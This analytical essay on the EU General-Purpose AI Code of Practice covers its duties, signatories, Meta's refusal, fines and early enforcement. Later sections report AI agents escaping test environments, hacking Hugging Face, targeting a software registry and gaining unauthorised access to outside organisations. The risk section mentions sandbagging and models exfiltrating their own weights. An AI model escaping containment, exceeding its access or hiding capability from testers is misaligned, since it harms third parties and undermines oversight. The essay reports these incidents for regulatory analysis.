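# Should frontier AI companies sign the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice?

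## What is the code, and what does a company promise by signing it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies developing large AI models can follow to show that they meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, but one part covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is called its provider, and a provider that has signed the code is called a signatory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

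The code has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two apply to every provider. The third is by far the longest and applies only to the few companies with the most capable models.

A company that refuses to sign still has to obey the Act, so what a signature adds depends on what the law already demands.

### The law underneath

Every provider has four duties under Article 53. It must keep technical documentation of the model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European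 Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as amended to July 2026, includes an exception for a provider that releases its model openly, under a free licence and with the parameters public. Such a provider is exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

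Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces in full. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". A compliance officer can't tell from this wording how much protection is adequate or how soon an incident must be reported.

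Codes of practice exist to answer such questions. Article 56 makes the AI Office responsible for getting them written, and a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a formal European standard replaces it. Providers that don't rely on a code must show "alternative adequate means", some other way of complying that the Commission can assess. The drafters were also under pressure because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the Commission could impose common rules of its own if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

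The duties began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For models that were already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against model providers still started on time, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

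### Who wrote the code

Thirteen independent experts, whom the Commission appointed as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, wrote the code. They released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. By the Commission's final count, more than 1,000 participants contributed comments, including model developers, academics, civil society groups, rightsholders and national authorities. The final text came more than two months after the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 and about three weeks before the duties began. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, later confirmed that the code was adequate.

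Working Group 1 handled transparency and copyright. The other three, whose titles appear in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, divided up the safety work:

- Matthias Samwald chaired Working Group 2, on risk assessment.
- Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chaired Working Group 3, on technical risk mitigation.
- Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Working Group 4, on governance.

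Bengio therefore led one of the four groups, not the code as a whole, and he signed the safety chapter jointly with the other two chairs and six vice-chairs.

### Transparency and Copyright

The Transparency chapter sets out how a signatory meets the first two duties of Article 53. The signatory fills in a Model Documentation Form, which covers details such as the model's architecture, intended tasks, performance and licence terms, and keeps it current. It gives some parts of the form to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and other parts to firms building on the model. If such a firm needs more information to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, the signatory has 14 days to supply it. The public summary of training content is separate, and the AI Office has issued its own template for it.

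The Copyright chapter contains a single commitment, to draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and carry it out. A signatory promises that its web crawlers will not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, will avoid known piracy sites, and will respect machine-readable notices by which rightsholders refuse the use of their work. It also promises safeguards against output that infringes copyright, and a contact point for complaints. The chapter's text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, leaves EU copyright law itself unchanged. Article 53 requires only a proper copyright policy, and signing gives a company a way to show that it has one, but no defence against a publisher who sues.

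### The ten commitments on safety and security

The third chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), is 40 pages long. Much of it depends on the phrase "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of such models accept as the best available. The standard therefore changes over time, and a test that satisfied the promise in 2025 may fall short of it now.

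A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models. The framework must describe the company's risk levels, the protections needed at each level, and when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. The company must review the framework at least every 12 months and list in the review any times it failed to follow its own rules.

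**Identifying risks.** Whatever it thinks of their likelihood, every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, chiefly that a model makes it easier to develop or use such weapons;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including critical infrastructure;
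- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

**Analysing the risks.** The company then gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a single word such as "moderate". The testing rules are stricter. Testers must try at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as criminals seeking to misuse it would, and must guard against sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability because it has detected the test.

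For each systemic risk, qualified evaluators with no financial or managerial tie to the signatory must test the model, as well as the company's own staff, with two exceptions. The first applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the signatory must have inside knowledge of the reference model, which in most cases means it is one of the signatory's own. A company's next flagship will rarely qualify, because it is usually sold on its higher scores. The second exception applies when a signatory searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It may then proceed without outside evaluators, but must treat their absence as extra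 uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Signatories also promise that after release they will give suitable independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and may not ordinarily delay publication of findings for more than 30 business days.

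**Deciding whether the risk is acceptable.** A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and assess the risks again, and where necessary restrict or withdraw the model. This is the strictest requirement in the chapter, but each company decides what counts as acceptable. The chapter sets no common limit, so two signatories could set different limits and both keep their promise. For the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must justify these tiers in writing and leave a safety margin for flawed tests and failing safeguards.

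**Safety and security mitigations.** The fifth commitment concerns the model's behavior and requires safeguards that withstand attempts to remove or get around them. Samwald and colleagues give examples, including cleaning the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages, but don't prescribe any one of them.

The sixth commitment concerns theft. A signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. "Insiders" include AI models that might copy their own parameters out of the company. The code does not spell out defence against a foreign intelligence service in the same way, though companies must consider "other expected threat actors". The commitment does not apply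 to a model weaker than one anybody can already download.

In the **Model Report**, the signatory tells the AI Office how it applied its framework to a particular model. The report contains the case for regarding the risks as acceptable, the conditions under which that case would fail, all relevant test results, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples are useful because it is hard for a regulator to tell from scores alone whether a test was any good. The report also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

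**Allocating responsibility.** The eighth commitment divides responsibility for risk within the company into four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance that it is adequate. A company can be presumed to comply if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or product development. Signatories must fund these jobs properly and promote a "healthy risk culture", one sign of which is that nobody is punished for reporting a danger to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, offers a legal analysis and a checklist for applying the commitment. It concentrates on the division of jobs because the need for clarification was greatest there.

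The deadlines for reporting a serious incident run from the day the company learns that its model was directly or indirectly involved. The company needs only a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
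| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The company sends the report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

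**Documentation.** A signatory keeps detailed records on each model for at least ten years and shows them to the AI Office on request. Companies publish only summaries of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose a signatory finalises plans on 4 January 2027 for a training run that will pass 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 of the Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this, so the notice is due by 18 January. A company that had not signed the code would have the same legal duty.

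If the company uses the full two weeks, its management must approve the framework within four weeks of the notice, by 15 February. The company must then get the complete, unredacted text to the AI Office within five business days, by 22 February. A company with earlier models will be revising an existing framework. During training, staff run lighter tests at points fixed in advance, such as whenever the computing used reaches a certain amount. The company keeps records but doesn't have to report at this stage.

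Release is planned for Tuesday 1 June. The full risk assessment, including the outside evaluators' work, has to be finished by then. According to the chapter, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so the evaluators should start by early May, and a public call to find them should open around the beginning of April.

On 1 June the company sends the AI Office its Model Report, redacting only what national security law requires. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim version at release and the rest within 15 business days, by 22 June. The interim version must explain why the company judged the risks acceptable, but the test results behind that judgement can arrive up to three weeks after the public gets the model. The code does not require the AI Office to approve the release.

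Firms building on the model receive their part of the documentation form, and the public can read the summary of training content and whatever the company publishes from its framework and Model Report. If the model is still among the company's most capable, the company should give the AI Office an updated Model Report by 1 December, unless the model's abilities have not changed or a stronger model is less than a month away. If the company learned on 10 August that thieves had copied the model's parameters, its first incident report would be due by 15 August.

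## Which companies signed, which did not, and why?

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission named the first companies to sign. The 26 companies included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025).

The list has grown and shrunk since then. In April 2026 the European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 signatories of the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. By September the Commission had removed eight names and added one, AI Studio Delta, which left 21 plus xAI. The eight are Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. The Commission gives no reason on the page. Some may have withdrawn, which signatories can do at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission may also have concluded that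 some were not model developers, since the code is meant for companies that develop a general-purpose model or might do so. None of the eight builds frontier models, and no large developer on the list had dropped out by September.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach. Most of the 21 have nothing close to a model with systemic risk, so only the two short chapters apply to them. The safety chapter matters mainly for Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Meta, Nvidia and Apple, which all build their own models, have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

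### What the signatories said

OpenAI announced on 11 July 2025, one day after the code was published, that it would sign if the AI Board approved the text unchanged. In an update to *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), the company said it would use the code to demonstrate compliance. Its longer statement, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, presents the code as close to the company's existing practice. It cites the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and the system cards the company publishes with major models.

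Most of that statement is about business, though. EU countries are among OpenAI's biggest markets, and the company used the occasion to launch a European campaign for data centres, school programmes and government partnerships. It had already applied to join consortiums for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". OpenAI therefore has reasons unrelated to safety to stay on good terms with Brussels. A year later, in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), it still backed the code while asking for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules. By then it also had a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the code and other new laws.

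Anthropic gave the reason most directly concerned with safety. It had argued before that frontier companies should be required to have frameworks documenting how they identify, assess and reduce risks, and it welcomed the code for making these mandatory for signatories. The company said the frameworks would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. The requirement served Anthropic's interests as well as its principles, because it added little to what the company already did and made rivals that signed do the same. Anthropic's one condition was that the code stay flexible enough to allow corrections, since it had revised its own policy several times in under two years, most recently to clarify which attackers one of its security standards covers.

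Google signed, but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could harm European competitiveness. The complaint about approvals is puzzling, because the code does not require the AI Office to approve a release, and any delay would come from the company's own preparation. The complaint about trade secrets is stronger, because the AI Office receives a nearly unredacted Model Report, although the public sees at most a summary from which the company has removed its secrets. Google said it was signing in the hope that the code "as applied" would help bring AI tools to Europeans promptly, and it promised to keep arguing for that.

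Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on 18 July that the company would probably sign. He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry (PPC Land, *Microsoft to sign EU AI code while Meta refuses compliance*). Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's head of European government affairs, confirmed the decision at the end of the month. She said Microsoft was signing to build trust in its models, support European AI and demonstrate compliance with EU law (CIO Dive, 2025). She added that the AI Act was complex and "would benefit from simplification".

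The public record on Mistral AI, the French developer, consists mainly of its actions. It was the first leading company to agree to sign, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Shortly before, it had joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. The Commission declined, as The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported. These positions are reasonably compatible, since a company can want a law delayed and still choose the easiest way to comply once the delay is refused. The 2026 postponement for high-risk systems gave the companies only part of what they had asked for.

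### xAI's partial signature

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted the Safety and Security chapter and left out the other two. In a post on X at the end of July 2025 it said that it supported AI safety, but it called the copyright provisions an overreach and described other requirements as harmful to innovation.

A company that leaves out a chapter still has the duties behind it, so xAI has to meet all four duties in Article 53. It cannot use the Code to prove that it complies on transparency and copyright, and the European Commission says it will have to do so through alternative adequate means. In return, xAI has not made the promises in those chapters, such as keeping its crawlers away from known piracy sites or answering a customer's request for information within 14 days.

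xAI signed only the safety chapter, the most demanding of the three, so the cost of safety testing was evidently not its main worry. Meta, which refused to sign any of the code, could likewise have signed the other chapters if it had objected only to the copyright chapter or only to the safety chapter.

### Meta's two objections

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his objections that the code creates "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also cited the concerns of 45 European companies, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs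 guidelines*. Kaplan did not say which measures he meant, so anyone testing the second objection has to choose which ones to examine.

The Copyright chapter's promise to install technical safeguards against infringing output may go beyond the AI Act. Article 53 of the Act requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' opt-outs, so the code's rule that crawlers must obey machine-readable opt-outs adds detail to an existing duty. But Article 53 does not mention output, and a company reading only that article would not have found a duty to build such safeguards. Kaplan is right on this point, though "far beyond" is a stretch. The Commission could fairly argue that any serious copyright policy has to deal with output, since a model that recites a protected novel may infringe copyright whatever the AI Act says.

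The clearest example in the safety chapter of the Code going further than Article 55 is the eighth commitment, on how a company divides responsibility for risk among its staff. None of the article's four duties deals with that. A provider that left those responsibilities unclear could still meet the wording of Article 55, but it would break its commitment if it had signed the Code.

A risk assessment is less reliable when its author answers to the executive who wants to ship the product, and the commitment reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries, according to the European Commission's 2026 analysis. These are good reasons to think that a company organised this way will carry out its legal duties better, but they don't make this structure a legal duty.

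The Commission has also read the code broadly in practice. In April 2026 it was in talks with Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the EU. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out that Anthropic had committed to the code, and said this required it to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, Reuters). The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, but Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, so the Commission might reach the same result without the code. Still, Regnier relied on the code, and a company deciding whether to sign should expect him to do so again.

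So Meta's second objection is partly correct. The Commission usually replies that the code is voluntary and that the Commission and the AI Board have found it adequate. But adequacy means only that following the code is enough to comply with the Act, and the code could still contain more than the Act requires. The better answer is that a company that dislikes the extra measures can comply in another way. Even then it does not escape them completely, because the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with those in the code.

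The objection about legal uncertainty is weaker, because the code is much more specific than the Act about security and incident reports. A signatory therefore knows better than a non-signatory what the regulator expects in those areas.

Kaplan's complaint does fit some of the text. The Commission published that analysis of how to interpret the eighth commitment fifteen months after the code appeared, so companies that reorganised themselves in 2025 did so without it. However, although the AI Office will review the code at least every two years, an updated version applies only to companies that sign it afresh. A signatory can also leave if it dislikes how the Commission interprets the current version.

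### The difficulty with open models

Meta built its position in AI on Llama, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download. The Act's exemption for openly released models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. The Code's safety chapter applies to these models, and it is harder for an open developer to follow than for a closed one. OpenAI can filter what users type into ChatGPT, block an abusive account, or withdraw a model. A company that has published a model's parameters can do none of this for the copies on other people's computers. Users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer may never hear of an incident it helped cause. Before release, the developer would have to be satisfied that the risks were acceptable even without the safeguards.

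Most of this burden comes from the Act. Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks however they release their models, so refusing to sign doesn't remove that duty. Mistral also releases many models openly, and it signed. Kaplan's statement did not raise the issue, so it is only a guess that the issue influenced Meta's decision.

### Washington and Meta since 2025

The US administration also objected to the code, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). "Forcing" overstates it, since Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only one of the three chapters. But companies did face pressure. Bertuzzi also reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

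A year later, in June 2026, the US government was pressing Meta to let it review the company's most capable models before release. Meta was the last major US developer that had not agreed to this, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relies on a New York Times report. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed in May, and OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government on such tests. Meta's position in the US makes it harder to explain its refusal to sign the EU code purely by the code's faults.

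Although Meta did not sign the European code, in late September 2026 it joined Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in a White House commitment on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly drafted it himself (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the European code, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the commitment.

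In the summer of 2026, Meta also signed a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content. De Biase (2026), in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*, took this as a sign that the company had come to accept the European approach. That is a lot to infer from a promise to label content, and in September Meta was still not on the list of signatories to the general-purpose code. How it will comply without signing is becoming a more pressing question, because on 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it of the coming EU release of its AI agent Muse (Κωστάκη, 2026, *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*).

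### Chinese developers

Chinese developers stayed away from the labelling code as well. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, but *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, identifies only one Chinese-owned company among them, the computer maker Lenovo. The analysis describes a dilemma that probably applies to the general-purpose code too. Signing in order to expand in Europe might prompt Beijing to restrict the export of a developer's best models' parameters, but staying out means higher compliance costs and no say in how the rules develop. Signatories of the general-purpose code have that say through a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works out how to apply the code.

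Europeans are using these models anyway. Siemens, for instance, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. Huxiu attributes much of the demand to low prices and to companies' ability to run the models on their own machines. The US government's temporary export controls on Anthropic's best models in June 2026 added to the appeal by showing European customers that they could suddenly lose access to an American supplier's models.

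## Does signing make compliance easier and scrutiny lighter?

The European Commission tells signatories that they can prove compliance with the AI Act by following the code, and that the AI Office will mostly check whether they do. The Act itself lets them prove compliance this way. The Commission describes the AI Office's approach in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which appeared eight days after the code, and in the questions and answers on its website.

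The Commission expects signing the code to reduce companies' paperwork and give them more predictability. When it sets a fine, it "may take into account" the commitments a company has carried out as a reason to lower the amount. It also promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith.

Signing alone does very little to make compliance easier or scrutiny lighter. It signals an intent to follow the code, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), and only commitments the company has implemented can count towards a smaller fine.

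The first-year leniency also gave signatories less of an advantage than it seemed to, because the Commission had no enforcement powers over anyone until 2 August 2026. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's commentary, warned of a two-tier system that would shield signatories for a year and leave everyone else exposed. But the guidelines say the Commission will fine providers who are "not fully compliant on that date", so a non-signatory that used the year to comply was in much the same position. Signatories mainly got a promise of close collaboration, and even that may not have been exclusive to them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, remembers the AI Office as very cooperative before August 2026 and doesn't limit the remark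 to signatories.

### Evidence, but no presumption of conformity

The code does not give signatories a presumption of conformity, a stronger form of protection in EU law for companies that follow an official European standard. Such a company counts as complying with the duties that the standard covers, and a regulator who disagrees has to show why. The European Commission (2025) draws this contrast between the code and such standards in paragraph 100 of the guidelines.

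A signatory can show compliance with the Act using a kind of evidence that the Commission has accepted in advance as adequate. It must still show that it did what it promised, and the Commission can still conclude that it fell short of the law. People can mistake this arrangement for a presumption of compliance because the Commission advertises "legal certainty" and the code's eighth commitment contains a presumption for companies that divide responsibility for risk in a certain way. That presumption concerns only whether the company has kept the commitment.

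According to the European Commission's questions and answers, the code "does not impose obligations". The Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, so a signatory that updates a Model Report late seems to have broken a commitment without necessarily breaking the law. It would have to prove in some other way that it met its duties under the Act, as a non-signatory must from the start.

### Complying without the code

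A provider that relies on alternative adequate means instead of the code chooses its own measures, reports them to the AI Office and explains how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests comparing those measures with the code's, so a company that doesn't sign still has to know the code about as well as a signatory does.

Not signing gives a company more freedom over outside testing but less certainty that it complies. A signatory that wants to release a new flagship model without independent evaluators must qualify for one of the code's two exceptions. A non-signatory can argue that its own staff are better at the job. But Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, and the company won't know whether the AI Office accepts this argument until the office responds, which may be long after release.

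Mätzler reads the first formal requests as showing that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Non-signatories must comply with the Act but are not legally required to follow the chapters. But if the AI Office checks every provider against the chapters, refusing to sign saves less work than it appears to.

The European Commission's General FAQ says that non-signatories "may also be subject to a larger number of requests for information" and to more requests for access to their models for testing. It explains that the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. That is plausible, because a signatory has already sent in a nearly complete Model Report. By the same reasoning, a non-signatory that volunteered equally detailed documents should attract no extra requests, although it has no assurance of this.

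The claim that signing reduces paperwork is most believable for small providers, who only have to follow the two short chapters and get a ready-made form. A frontier company that signs must write a framework, report on each model and keep records for ten years. Under the guidelines, every provider of a model with systemic risk is expected to report proactively, whether or not it signs, so signing helps these providers know what to write but probably doesn't reduce how much they write.

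### What a fine could cost

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage limit therefore applies only to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 5 percent of its turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Signing can lower the fine the Commission sets, but not the maximum it can impose. The guidelines don't guarantee a reduction or specify its size. If the Commission considered a €200 million fine appropriate for the larger company and reduced it by a tenth for the company's work under the code, signing would have saved the company €20 million.

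Whether or not a company signs, the Commission can also require it to add safeguards or withdraw a model from the market, which might cost a frontier developer more than a fine. Firms that build on a model can lodge a complaint against its provider in either case.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received them, but would not name the companies. The questions covered how companies protect their models from theft, give outside evaluators access, handle safety recommendations from outsiders, and monitor models after release. If a company does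 not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and it can fine a company that ignores that one.

A separate batch, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. At most 29 companies had signed the Copyright chapter that summer, going by the Commission's lists, so at least two of the recipients had not signed it. But the Commission chose the recipients because they had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

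Virkkunen also told Euractiv that the Commission did not send the safety requests to every provider, because it had been in very close dialogue with some of them in recent months. This is the best public hint that cooperation reduces formal scrutiny, but it is weak evidence that signing does. A non-signatory can also have such dialogue, and she didn't say which companies received no request.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

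In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the Commission's demands on 12 October.

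The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That was still the position on 6 December.

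OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole code and were still questioned, so signing clearly gives no immunity. These cases can't show whether signing lightens scrutiny, because the questions were prompted by breaches that any regulator would probably have pursued. A fair test would need a comparable incident at a company that hasn't signed, and no such case is public.

xAI is little use as a comparison, since it signed the safety chapter and the questions were about safety. That leaves Meta among the large American developers of frontier models. Little is public about its dealings with the AI Office beyond its notice that Muse was coming to the EU. Even a full count of requests would be hard to interpret, because a company with fewer advanced models on the European market gives the office less to ask about. The first fine imposed on a signatory would be better evidence, if the Commission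 explains whether it gave credit for the code.

### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach publicly and also notified the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026).

Its record on other incidents is less good. Independent security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that the company had filed no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations.

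Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which the agents turned a German-language wiki into a makeshift discussion forum. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that OpenAI did and that the Commission confirmed this, but Euractiv says it did not. Both accounts seem to rest on the same remarks by the Commission's spokesman in early September. Euractiv is probably right, because it had covered those remarks itself and repeated its version ten days after Hennis wrote.

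OpenAI may not have had to report the wiki. A dormant wiki full of chatter doesn't obviously involve any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cyberattacks, which describes the Hugging Face breach fairly well but not the wiki. The code's deadlines set how quickly a signatory must report, but they don't help much in deciding whether an unusual event counts as a serious incident. Herbosch argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

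### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both breaches happened during tests, and lawyers have questioned whether the Commission can act on them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the law covers models that escape.

The Commission has several possible answers. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this because it covers risks from a model's development. The Act also requires at least one step before release, which is to give notice that a model will cross the computing threshold. And the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although lawmakers probably had planned trials in mind rather than accidents.

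Much may depend on which models were involved. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's two was its flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, it would struggle to invoke an exclusion for work done before a model reaches the market. If it was not, the Commission could wait for the release. A company that sells a model after such an incident needs a risk assessment that takes the incident into account, and the exclusion does not let it leave out what its own tests revealed.

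The code applies earlier, since its commitments on testing and acceptable risk already hold during training. Signatories also promise to act on near misses, which the Act never mentions. Hennis points out that a near miss can require a signatory to reassess its whole framework or update a Model Report.

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore made promises about a stage of development that the Act may not cover, and Meta has not. The Commission relied on Anthropic's promise in April, when it discussed models that the company had not yet released in Europe. But signing the code does not turn its promises into law. If a court held that the exclusion applied, the Commission could say that the companies had broken their promises, but it would struggle to fine them for that alone. Signing widens what the Commission can reasonably ask about, but probably not what it can punish. The wider scrutiny is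 a real disadvantage for a company that expects accidents in testing.

### The taskforce and a small regulator

In return, signatories get regular access to the regulator that will assess their compliance. Most have joined the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* records that the meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with specific measures in the safety and copyright chapters. The first formal requests, on the same two subjects, went out less than six weeks later. Unlike Meta, taskforce members had an opportunity to ask what was coming, though this doesn't prove that they knew.

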